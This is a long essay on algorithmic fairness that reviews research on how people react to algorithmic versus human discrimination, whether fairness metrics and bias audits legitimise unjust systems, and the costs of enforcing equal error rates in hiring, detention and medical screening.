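Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected to Smart Check before the first test showed any bias, so the technology had hardly reassured them. Critics who say that fairness metrics legitimise unfair systems expect most people to be more easily reassured. They predict that people object less when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, that a good score on a fairness metric reduces objections further, and that institutions then face less pressure to change. Psychologists have tested the first prediction many times, the second only indirectly and the third hardly at all.

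### Outrage at algorithms and at people

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, compared how people judge gender and racial disparities in decisions made by an algorithm and by a person. Participants were less likely to see the algorithm's decisions as biased, even if they belonged to a stigmatised group. The algorithm's decisions also made them more likely to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory outcome.

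*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react once they know that discrimination has occurred. Most use a story about an invented company, AeonTech, that hires almost no women. In the basic version, an outside audit traces this to the company's ratings of applications, from one to five stars, which are systematically lower for women. Some participants read that an algorithm gives the ratings, and others that a human resources specialist does. The story is otherwise the same, and participants then rate how angry, outraged and disgusted they are.

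These are the main comparisons. The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The fourth row's figure was calculated from the published averages.

| Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 Americans | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
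| 458 Americans | Outrage at the company (0–100) | 65 | 60 | Not significant |
| 211 Americans | Negative view of the company (0–100) | 54 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

An effect of 0.42 is moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, then about 62% of the time the one who had read about the human would be more outraged. The difference was not significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. That can raise the chance of a false positive, but the final result is strong enough to survive a correction, and five further versions of the study also found effects, ranging from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general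 public. In that sample, the reduction in outrage was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group that the algorithm had harmed.

Outrage at the company follows a different pattern. In the study with 458 people, Bigman and colleagues measured it before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Participants were already more outraged beforehand at a company that screened applicants by algorithm (24) than at one that used a specialist (11). News of the discrimination then added 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist, so the company with the algorithm provoked a smaller increase but ended up no better off. It did slightly better when participants compared two companies side by side (fourth row), but it also received less praise if its algorithm had favoured women.

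Studies outside hiring have found similar results. University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) reports research in which people minded price differences based on their age or sex less if they knew an algorithm had set the price. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision if it came from AI, because they thought AI was fairer. However, that decision was not necessarily discriminatory.

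### Why people might excuse an algorithm

Bonezzi and Ostinelli argue that people expect an algorithm to ignore who it is judging and apply the same rules to everyone. Bigman and colleagues argue that people do not think an algorithm can dislike women. If people assume equal treatment, fairness metrics that show unequal treatment should change their minds. But if they excuse the algorithm because they think it has no prejudice, the metrics may have little effect, since the participants in Bigman's studies already knew that the algorithm gave women lower ratings.

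Bigman's team tested its explanation in three ways. They first asked participants how prejudiced the algorithm or the specialist was, and found that this accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage. That is only a correlation, so they next varied who had written the software, in a study with 783 people. These are the average levels of outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who discriminated | Outrage |
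|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for hostility to women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company founded by women, with equal pay | 4.96 |

The discrimination was identical in all four versions. When the programmers seemed sexist, people were as outraged at the algorithm as at the human. When the programmers had a good record on equality, outrage fell well below the level for an algorithm of unknown origin. This also matters for the second claim, because it shows that reassuring people about a vendor can soften their reactions to discrimination they know has happened. However, the reassurance was about the vendor's staff, not the software's results.

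In the third test, which was less successful, the team described the same algorithm to 737 people, either as a calculating tool or as something like a human with its own tastes. The human-like description raised the algorithm's perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more forgiving of machines that seem human, which would cancel out the effect. That is plausible, but it means perceived prejudice cannot be the only thing that determines outrage.

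Among the Norwegian technology workers, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of technology does not seem to explain it.

### When people judge algorithms more harshly

Some experiments have found that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) found that people thought less of an assessment if they believed an algorithm had made it than if they believed a human had, although the assessments were identical. This is compatible with Bigman's results, since people can dislike a company's use of an algorithm and still be less shocked when the algorithm discriminates than when a person does.

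The conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) is harder to reconcile with these findings. It reports four studies with 1,252 people in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, and it is not clear why the results conflict. The outrage gap may depend on details of the story or the sample rather than being a stable feature of how people see machines.

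*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system discriminated, but did not condemn the system itself in the same way. A critic of tech-washing would consider this a fairly good outcome, because developers and users can change their behaviour.

People care when an algorithm harms them. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, told 191 women about a company whose recruiting algorithm was biased. On a 7-point scale, the women rated the company 2.5 if the algorithm had disadvantaged women and 3.6 if it had favoured them. The study had no human recruiter for comparison, so it cannot show whether the women would have been angrier at a person.

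Explaining how algorithms become biased may not make people more critical of them. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima et al., 2025) reports a hiring experiment with 716 people. Telling participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views. Information about systemic injustice made people from historically advantaged groups more negative about discriminatory algorithms, but made people from disadvantaged groups more positive.

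### What a metric or an audit adds

To test the second claim directly, researchers could describe the same unfair system to all participants, tell a random half that it had passed a bias audit, and compare how many people in each group objected. No such experiment seems to have been published, but existing studies each cover part of the question.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) came closest to showing people a fairness metric. The researchers told 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that an algorithm would decide whether they earned a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. Half saw a table with error rates of about 6% for every group. The others saw rates such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker then received a pass or fail, actually assigned at random,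 and rated the fairness of the process on a 7-point scale.

Unequal error rates lowered the fairness rating by 0.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, while failing lowered it by one point. People who passed under the biased algorithm therefore tended to think it fairer than people who failed under the unbiased one. In the study's regression, unequal error rates lowered the rating by about one point if an outside company had built the algorithm, but made almost no difference if the organisation's own staff had built it. Outside vendors such as HireVue may therefore have more to gain from a good result, or more to lose from a bad one.

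Because every participant saw a table, the experiment cannot show whether the equal rates reassured people or the unequal ones alarmed them. The critics' argument depends on the first explanation. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) supports the second. Its participants first read that a bank's automated adviser helped customers in general, and then saw how well it worked for different groups. Learning of a disparity reduced trust even among people whose own group did better. This supports the defenders of measurement, since it shows that an unfavourable metric can make people more critical.

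Audit statements have had mixed results. *Who wants to be hired by AI?* (Xiong and Kim, 2025) tested job advertisements based on New York City's Local Law 144. Some said that a third party audited the company's use of AI "to ensure ethical hiring practices", while others offered candidates information about the AI. According to the researchers' summary, *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, advertisements with this kind of information produced more trust than ones that mentioned AI without it. The sample advertisement in the summary gives no audit result, so the mere existence of an audit may reassure people. But when an advertisement discussed hiring bias, offering information worked better than mentioning an audit. Most participants also doubted that AI could reduce bias, even if the company had its AI audited.

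Telling job applicants that hiring software is fair can backfire. University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a survey experiment with nearly 250 people, after which the researchers warned employers that applicants will not believe such claims and may resent them. By contrast, an online study of 404 people in the proceedings of AIRES (2021), a conference on AI ethics, found that drawing attention to AI's potential to reduce human bias affected how fair people thought an AI interview was. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which covers AI certificates and labels in general, cites one experiment in which a label increased trust and another that found no evidence of an increase.

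In an experiment that Northeastern University describes, people thought hiring algorithms were fairest when the company said the software was blind to characteristics such as sex and race, and they were also more motivated to apply. PredPol made a similar promise about race. A vendor may therefore be able to reassure applicants with such a promise, without measuring whether its software is fair.

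Sarial-Abi and Giannetti provide the best evidence that a technical explanation can soften reactions to a known disparity. They told 422 women that a university's algorithm had made a mistake in offering online courses to female students. When the mistake disadvantaged women, participants rated the university 4.7 out of 7 if the mistake came from a statistical rule and 4.1 if it did not, an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. But other technical explanations made reactions worse. Black Americans were less willing to recommend a hospital chain if its facial recognition failed because of unrepresentative training data (3.2 against 4.0). They also thought less of an insurer if its algorithm used a proxy for race (1.8 against 2.3). So whether a technical explanation reassures people depends on its content.

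### From attitudes to decisions

Critics worry about weaker outrage mainly because they expect it to lead to fewer complaints, lawsuits and reforms. Bonezzi and Ostinelli did find that people were less willing to act. But when Bigman and colleagues asked the Norwegian technology workers whether their company should apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women, the answers did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human. With only 155 people, a small difference could easily have gone undetected.

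The algorithm's lower rating on legal liability may have been the right answer, because the question was about intentional discrimination and participants had read that this requires intent. The experiment did not cover disparate impact claims, like those against Workday, which do not depend on motive.

The closest test on institutions is *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020). It asks participants to decide, as managers, whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending after reading an opinion article about algorithmic bias. The experiment varies the arguments participants read, not whether a system has passed an audit, and the decisions are hypothetical. No study seems to have measured whether regulators, courts or employers examine a system less closely when it scores well on a fairness metric. For now, the evidence for the third claim has to come from cases such as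 Amsterdam's, where a good test result let officials continue and a bad one led them to stop.

Institutions may also fail to act because their staff do not see the problem. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reports a hiring experiment in which 76 of the 130 people who worked with a biased algorithm did not notice the bias, which a fairness metric could have revealed.

Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people who object less to algorithms are not necessarily mistaken. In a field experiment by Mallory Avery and colleagues, the gender gap in completed job applications narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them, and survey answers suggest that women expected bias from human evaluators. Giving evaluators the AI's scores also closed a gender gap in their own assessments. The researchers calculate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less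 gender diversity than hiring without it.

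## The argument that a fair algorithm can serve an unjust purpose

Amsterdam's welfare recipients thought that the city should not score applicants, even if it distributed its errors evenly. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this kind of objection through satire. Its deadpan case study describes an invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, that kills old people and turns them into food. One program searches social media and phone data for people with few social ties, another picks out those who look over 60 in photographs, and drones collect them. The researchers offer to make the system ethical by applying fairness, accountability and transparency, three principles popular in their field.

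### How the mulching algorithm passes

For fairness, they test the algorithm on 900 images of employees and relatives, divided into 30 groups by race and gender. It selects white cisgender (non-transgender) men far more often than most other people. The company's engineers respond by adding data on 3,000 more people, mainly women, trans people and people of colour. These are some of the results, with the averages calculated from the paper's figures:

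| Share selected for mulching | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Native American trans women | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Lowest rate in any group | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Highest rate in any group | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of the 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

White cisgender men are no safer than before, and every other group is in more danger. The paper calls these results "far fairer", and by demographic parity they are, because that metric compares groups and doesn't measure whether their treatment got better or worse. The new system would still fail the four-fifths rule, since 41.2 divided by 56.9 is about 0.72, but the engineers could presumably fix that with more data.

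The paper says it checks whether false positives and false negatives fall evenly, but its tables show selection rates. Reporting error rates would not have helped the victims either. A false positive here is someone the software wrongly classifies as old or friendless. If the company kills a person who really is both, that counts as a correct decision. An error rate therefore presupposes the system's purpose, which determines what counts as an error.

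For accountability, the drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and anyone who objects can speak to a human operator, who may reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. If they win, the company offers them a replacement elderly person at a discount. For transparency, the drone reads out every variable in the person's score, such as the number of birthday cards from relatives. The company also opens a website where anyone can try the model and waives its right to sue researchers who audit it, which makes it more open in this respect than the makers of COMPAS.

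The system now meets all three principles and still kills people for food, which is enough to refute the claim that a system that meets them is ethical. Keyes and colleagues have imaginary critics complain that the audit ignored "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle" and gave the company a "stamp of scientific approval".

Choosing a different metric doesn't solve this. In *Slurry-as-a-Service*, a sequel, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) apply the same satire to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make language models reflect the values of different communities. Their imaginary product scores very well on its metric, which is how closely the rate at which it mulches each group, including women, immigrants and dissidents, matches the rate the local community prefers. In a footnote, they say that they don't consider all alignment work evil, but doubt that treating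 values as a technical problem is enough.

### COMPAS without the racial gap

Real systems rarely have purposes that everyone rejects, so the argument is harder to apply to them. Narayanan applies it to COMPAS by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial disparity and asking whether using the tool would then be just.

Suppose Black and white defendants in Broward County had the same base rate of rearrest and COMPAS made errors at the same rates for both. If it were otherwise no more accurate than it really was, roughly 40% to 50% of the people it flagged would still not be rearrested, and a county that detained everyone it flagged would detain them too. Black and white defendants would be equally affected, but detention would do just as much harm to each person detained.

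Some objections to detaining defendants based on predictions don't depend on comparing races. One is that it denies defendants what the state owes each of them. It locks people up for what they might do, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and a score they can't understand or challenge weakens their procedural protections. Another is that detention harms people who are not defendants, particularly in communities where many people are already in prison.

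Narayanan has become more cautious about this. In his 2022 lecture on quantitative studies of discrimination, he called it "profoundly unjust" to take away someone's freedom because of such a prediction, especially when the predictions are only slightly better than random. In his 2026 essay on algorithmic fairness, he says he wants people to have the debate and is not taking a side.

Quantitative evidence can inform that debate if it measures something other than parity. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does such grave harm that it is justified only if the defendant is extremely dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment could identify such people. Their result depends on how well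 people can imagine being in jail, but unlike equal error rates, it helps to show whether detention is justified.

The best defense of COMPAS is that judges detained people on predictions long before they had software. If a county dropped the tool, its judges would go back to making those predictions themselves, just as Amsterdam's applications went back to caseworkers. The objection is to preventive detention, so it also applies to judges who use no software. A court could also use risk scores to detain fewer people. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, which found that algorithmic predictions could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

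A court that starts by predicting who will fail to appear may miss simpler solutions. In New York City, many people missed court dates for low-level offences because the summons form confused them. According to Narayanan, a clearer form and text-message reminders drastically reduced missed appearances. A model that predicted who would miss court might have been accurate and had equal error rates across groups, but officials could still have used it to jail people who had misunderstood a form.

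### Who has to prove discrimination

In his lecture, Narayanan also argued that the usual statistical methods miss much of the discrimination they are supposed to measure. He said that these methods have become "tools for justifying racism and excusing inaction", even when the researchers using them want racial justice.

Narayanan first criticizes the choice of null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers keep unless the data give them good reason to drop it. In studies of discrimination, the null hypothesis is almost always that there is no discrimination. About 1% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were Black when he spoke, but a quantitative researcher could not conclude from this that the companies discriminated, because Black people might have been less interested in the job. Narayanan replies that this default is a choice. Given all the other evidence of racism, researchers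 could presume that a disparity comes from discrimination and expect anyone who disagrees to prove otherwise.

The choice of default matters most when there is little data. If a small audit finds no statistically significant gap, the vendor can report no evidence of bias, even if the audit could not have detected a serious gap. Reversing the default would force a small employer to prove its innocence when a gap arose by chance. Narayanan's other suggestion seems better. He admires the way US discrimination law shifts the burden of proof between the two sides, as in the three steps that apply to Workday.

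### A 2.5% bias and a sevenfold gap

Narayanan then uses arithmetic to show how a bias too small to notice could still have large effects. About 7% of the workforce of these companies was Black, compared with 1% of chief executives. He imagines that rising from an entry-level job to the top takes 20 years of good performance, with a review every quarter, and that managers rate white employees slightly higher than equally good Black ones. He calculates that a difference of 2.5% per review is enough to produce the roughly sevenfold gap.

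The calculation works if each review multiplies an employee's chance of staying on course for the top job. After n reviews, the advantage is 1.025ⁿ:

| Years | Reviews | White employees' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.10 times |
| 5 | 20 | 1.64 times |
| 10 | 40 | 2.69 times |
| 15 | 60 | 4.40 times |
| 20 | 80 | 7.21 times |

With two reviews a year, the bias would have to be 5%. If the company instead averaged all 80 reviews at the end, the bias would not compound, and white employees' average would be only 2.5% higher. Real careers are probably somewhere in between. The calculation shows that a small bias could produce a gap of this size, but it doesn't show that bias caused the gap. Small differences of other kinds could compound in the same way.

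Narayanan estimates that a researcher would need tens of thousands of reviews to detect such a bias, and a rough calculation supports this. If 7% of the workforce is Black, and 80% of white employees' reviews are favourable compared with 78% of Black employees' reviews, an analyst would need about 54,000 reviews for a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. That is a lot for an outsider, but a company with 15,000 employees produces 60,000 quarterly reviews a year, so it could look for the bias itself. Narayanan's description of the bias as "practically invisible" is therefore too strong for the largest companies, although it may well be true for everyone outside them.

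### Snapshots, and who takes them

Most datasets are what Narayanan calls snapshots, collected from one system at one time, and bias audits usually are too. Suppose an applicant has to get past a résumé screener, a scored video and a manager, and women's impact ratio is 0.9 at each stage. Each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the whole process does not, because its ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. An audit of any one stage would still be accurate, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the result.

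Narayanan's main example is a 2018 study of Uber drivers, co-written by Uber employees. Women earned 7% less per hour than men. The study attributed this to where people drove, how long they had been driving for Uber and how fast they drove, and concluded that neither riders nor the algorithm discriminated. It mentioned only in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform. If passengers harass women until they quit, female drivers will have less experience on average, and adjusting for experience will remove the effect of the harassment from the estimate. Narayanan calls this explaining discrimination away. He has no data showing that harassment caused the gap, but the Uber dataset could not rule it out.

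Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) try to fix part of this problem in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*. They propose measuring "unjustified" disparities instead of the direct effect of race. This would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if nobody considered race. It answers the complaint that researchers adjust for too much. But someone still has to decide what counts as a qualification, and an applicant may lack one because of earlier discrimination.

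The organisation under suspicion often supplies the data as well. When technology companies faced criticism for employing few women and minority engineers, they published figures for their whole workforce, from which readers could learn little about the best-paid jobs. Uber once asked Narayanan to test whether outsiders could identify people in its trip records. He was keen to work with such rare data, but administrative problems ended the project. He later realised that regulators had been demanding those records, and that Uber could have used his findings about privacy to refuse.

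This criticism applies directly to several of the hiring audits but less to ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, which Narayanan describes as extremely unusual for that kind of work.

### Why call it a category error?

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness and justice are properties of systems such as employment and criminal justice, "not properties of the technical tools within" them. In its view, people who treat fairness as a property of the tool make an error similar to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, expecting another building, when the university is the way they are all organised.

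"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" lists five "traps" for researchers who overlook the social system around an algorithm. One, the framing trap, is leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its risk score recommends detention for 20% of the defendants who would not reoffend, whatever their race. A judge follows every such recommendation for Black defendants but overrides half of them for white defendants. The score still has equal false positive rates, as the vendor guaranteed, but among defendants who would not reoffend, the court detains 20% of those who are Black and 10% of those who are white. A related gap arose in Kentucky, where judges in different counties responded differently to the same risk assessment.

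A researcher can escape the framing trap by studying the judge too. The solutionism trap is closer to the problem in the mulching satire. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers who begin with a tool and gradually take in more of its surroundings never get a chance to ask whether anyone should build it. They also warn of "rhetorical closure", when the people involved declare a problem solved and move on. Designers who agree that fairness is a formula may assume that a system containing the formula is fair.

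Narayanan explains the category error by separating two meanings of the question "Can an algorithm be fair?" If the question is about the algorithm's statistics, he says, the answer has little to do with what happens to people. If it is about the whole decision-making system, nobody can answer it by looking only at the algorithm. On this view, the debate over COMPAS treated an answer about the algorithm's statistics as an answer about the whole system.

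The label goes a little too far. People sensibly call a coin or an exam unfair without examining the institution around it, and a résumé screener that rejected every woman would be unfair whatever recruiters did next. Narayanan himself accepts that "discriminatory algorithm" adequately describes a few cases, such as the biased screener that Amazon scrapped. The argument is more convincing about unbiased parts of a process, which cannot make the whole fair, than about seriously biased ones, which can be enough to make it unfair.

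### Bias as a diversion

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum went further than the criticism that fairness metrics miss things. In a 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that bias is real but that focusing on it draws attention away from bigger questions, including which systems should exist and who gets to decide. A company can admit with little risk that its system is biased, because the admission implies that a better version would be acceptable.

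One of their examples is facial recognition that works badly for women of colour. A developer can fix this by collecting more images of their faces, but that also makes the system a better surveillance tool and leaves the women it used to misidentify more exposed. Logan-Nolan's engineers do much the same when they add 3,000 people to their data. Whether equal accuracy is an improvement depends on how the system is used. It probably helps someone who wants to unlock a phone, but it may hurt someone the police want to track at a protest.

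Narayanan makes a similar argument about hiring. He suspects that many employers don't know how to identify good candidates and use impressive software to avoid facing this problem. If so, the software is a bandage over a broken process, and a bias audit is "a bandage for a bandage". He also thinks companies adopted the language of fairness because it threatened them much less than demands for systemic reform did.

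### Insufficient, or harmful?

The mulching satire proves that parity is insufficient, but it is poor evidence that parity does harm. To show that a metric made an unjust system look legitimate, a critic needs to find people who accepted the system because of the metric and would otherwise have opposed it. The satire's readers are not such people, because it works only if equal mulching rates fail to reassure them.

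The diversion argument also depends on attention to bias replacing attention to other injustices, but the two sometimes seem to go together. Narayanan's lecture describes a 2018 session at the main conference on algorithmic fairness where Terrence Wilkerson spoke about two false accusations of armed robbery, which had led to a total of two years in detention before trial. He described the harm of detention itself to researchers whose field had grown out of the dispute about COMPAS's error rates.

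Narayanan understandably considers it hard to test whether small improvements forestall deeper reform. A proper test would follow similar institutions with and without a fairness fix for long enough to see which ones reformed. But nobody assigns these fixes at random, and an institution that adopts one probably differs from the others in other ways. In 2022 Narayanan argued that quantitative methods, as researchers then used them to study discrimination, did more harm than good. The evidence better supports the view in his later essay that it is unclear whether the push for fairness in areas like hiring is merely ineffective or makes things worse.

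### Are algorithms easier to catch?

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein give a more optimistic account in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They start with how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who rejects a woman can give a plausible reason, and may sincerely believe it. Someone who builds a hiring algorithm has to choose the training data, the inputs and the outcome to predict. If the law requires companies to keep records of those choices, an investigator can examine each one and rerun the software with a different applicant to see what changes.

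This is a good reply to anyone who would rather return to unaided human judgement. It also helps with some of Narayanan's complaints, since an investigator with the full records would not have to rely on the figures a company chose to publish. But the authors say the benefits depend on the right legal requirements, and those have often been missing. COMPAS's weights are secret, Workday's bias tests are legally privileged, and most employers checked in New York had posted no audit.

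A system can be easy to inspect for discrimination and still be unjust. Logan-Nolan, for example, let anyone test its model. Using an algorithm can, however, make a system's purpose easier to question. A judge can detain someone without saying whether the aim is to punish, to protect the public or to make sure the person comes to court, but a developer has to tell the software what outcome to predict. Critics can then ask why a court should base its decision on that outcome.

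Narayanan agrees that algorithms force organisations to make their goals explicit, and wants the public to be able to see and influence those goals. He warns that in practice engineers may choose whatever is technically convenient. He says algorithms for allocating transplant organs have favoured utilitarian goals, such as saving as many lives as possible, over other moral considerations, such as whether some patients are more deserving. He calls this a massive shift in medical ethics that seems to have happened without much public awareness or debate.

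## Proposals to use metrics for audit and not as decision rules

A bad score on a fairness metric may reveal a problem worth investigating, though a good score cannot show that a system's purpose is just. Narayanan's view that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics goes back to *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook he wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt. They consider equal error rates worth checking, but say that nobody should treat any metric as a constraint that a system must satisfy.

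These proposals distinguish between using a metric as a diagnostic, where a result calls for investigation, and using it as a decision rule, where meeting a set condition is treated as proof that a system is fair. Vendors use metrics as decision rules when they advertise a passed audit, and legislators sometimes want to do the same. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk assessments to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement never became law.

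When a fairness metric is used as a decision rule, a pass can end an inquiry too early, as critics of the hiring audits complain. Forcing a system to pass can also make its decisions worse, sometimes for the people the rule is supposed to protect.

### What it costs to force the rates to be equal

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from a policy of estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone. Their main example is diabetes screening, where a blood test is a minor inconvenience and medical researchers recommend it for anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Using a health survey of about 15,000 US adults, Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimate that this policy would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. Among people without diabetes,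 it would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so false positive rates would also be unequal.

Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they should have, and some white Americans would have a test they don't need, with no offsetting benefit to anyone.

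The rates differ because the groups' risks are spread differently. A false positive rate counts every healthy person above the threshold, including people far above it, so it depends on how many people fall at each level of risk. It does not show whether the groups faced the same threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Hedden's coin example illustrated it in groups with equal base rates.

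Suppose finding a disease early is worth five times the cost of a test. Testing then makes sense for anyone with a risk above 20%. Two groups of 1,500 people each contain only patients with a 40% risk and patients with a 10% risk. If a test costs 1, testing someone at 40% risk has an average net benefit of 0.4 × 5 − 1 = 1, and testing someone at 10% risk has an average net benefit of 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5.

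| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 40% risk | 900 | 500 |
| People at 10% risk | 600 | 1,000 |
| People without the disease | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Tests, one threshold for everyone | 900 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 540/1,080 = 50% | 300/1,200 = 25% |
| Net benefit | 900 | 500 |
| Tests, equal false positive rates | 720 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 432/1,080 = 40% | 480/1,200 = 40% |
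| Net benefit | 720 | 400 |

To bring both rates to 40%, doctors have to turn away 180 high-risk people in group A, of whom 72 on average have the disease. They also have to test 200 more low-risk people in group B. This finds 20 more cases, but the burden of the tests is twice the benefit of finding them. As a result, each group loses a fifth of its benefit from testing.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of the paper, make the same argument about detention, using data from Broward County. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25%. Equal false positive rates would then require a threshold of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, as its discussion of them shows.) The county would detain some white defendants who fall below the 25% threshold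 and release some Black defendants who exceed it. They argue that most of the harm from those releases would fall on Black communities, because victims of violent crime usually know the offender.

This example is less convincing than the medical one because a patient who takes a test also gets the benefit, while a defendant in a cell gets nothing from the neighbours' safety. A policy can be best for a community on average and still wrong some of its members.

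A group's false positive rate can also improve while its situation gets worse. Suppose 400 defendants in a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 100 of them, a rate of 25%. Police then start arresting members of the group for minor drug offences. This adds 100 defendants, none of whom would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate falls to 100 out of 500, or 20%, because police have arrested more people.

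### How far the argument goes

When places are limited, a college may have to trade academic preparation against diversity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. Under five definitions of fairness from the technical literature, the college admitted a class that was both less diverse and less prepared than it could otherwise have chosen. But they concede that some simpler rules, including demographic parity and equal false positive rates, can be compatible with an efficient policy.

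The argument also requires accurate estimates of risk. If skewed arrest records make a score overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, a single threshold will in practice be stricter for them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say this problem has no perfect solution.

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further than Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, and say that the popular metrics are often poor even as diagnostics. A group may have a high false positive rate because it faces a stricter threshold, or only because more of its members have a high risk, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A gap between groups is therefore not enough to infer discrimination, but it can still be worth investigating, since an investigator can look at the thresholds and the data to find out which explanation is right. The harm comes when someone instead responds to the gap by adjusting decisions to make the rates equal.

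Corbett-Davies and colleagues put more trust in calibration. They found that a diabetes model that ignores race underestimates the risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Among patients with an estimated risk of 1.5%, the true risk is about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Fixing this makes the estimates more accurate for both groups. They warn that calibration is not enough to rule out discrimination. They also want designers to discuss the trade-offs openly, choose the outcome to predict with care, and consider what data to collect.

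### Green's three steps

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that this kind of analysis is still too narrow. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mostly take people's risks as given and ask what to do about them. Green asks why the risks differ and why a high risk leads to punishment. Where Black defendants have a higher base rate, even a perfectly accurate risk assessment would recommend detaining more of them. Green attributes the higher base rate to past and present discrimination, so the tool would punish people for conditions others imposed on them.

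His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps:

1. Ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decisions make it worse. If the answer to both questions is no, the usual metrics are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms that reduce the disparity before the decision, or reduce the harm to people who do badly in it.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms. Often it won't.

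For pretrial detention, the second step might lead to better access to education and housing, which can lower crime, or to a policy of offering high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them. In the third step, a state might use software to clear old criminal records automatically, as several states already do.

Green describes this as an escape from the impossibility theorem. The theorem is still true, but a difference in false positives between groups matters much less if a flag leads to help with housing. Some reforms take too long to help with immediate decisions. Better schools will not change the risk of a defendant whose case a judge must decide tomorrow. Other reforms are quicker, and Green cites jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. People will also disagree about whether a disparity reflects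 a hierarchy, so the first step requires a political judgement. Green accepts this and wants the public to take part in deciding whether to use algorithms at all.

### Whether to predict, and what to publish

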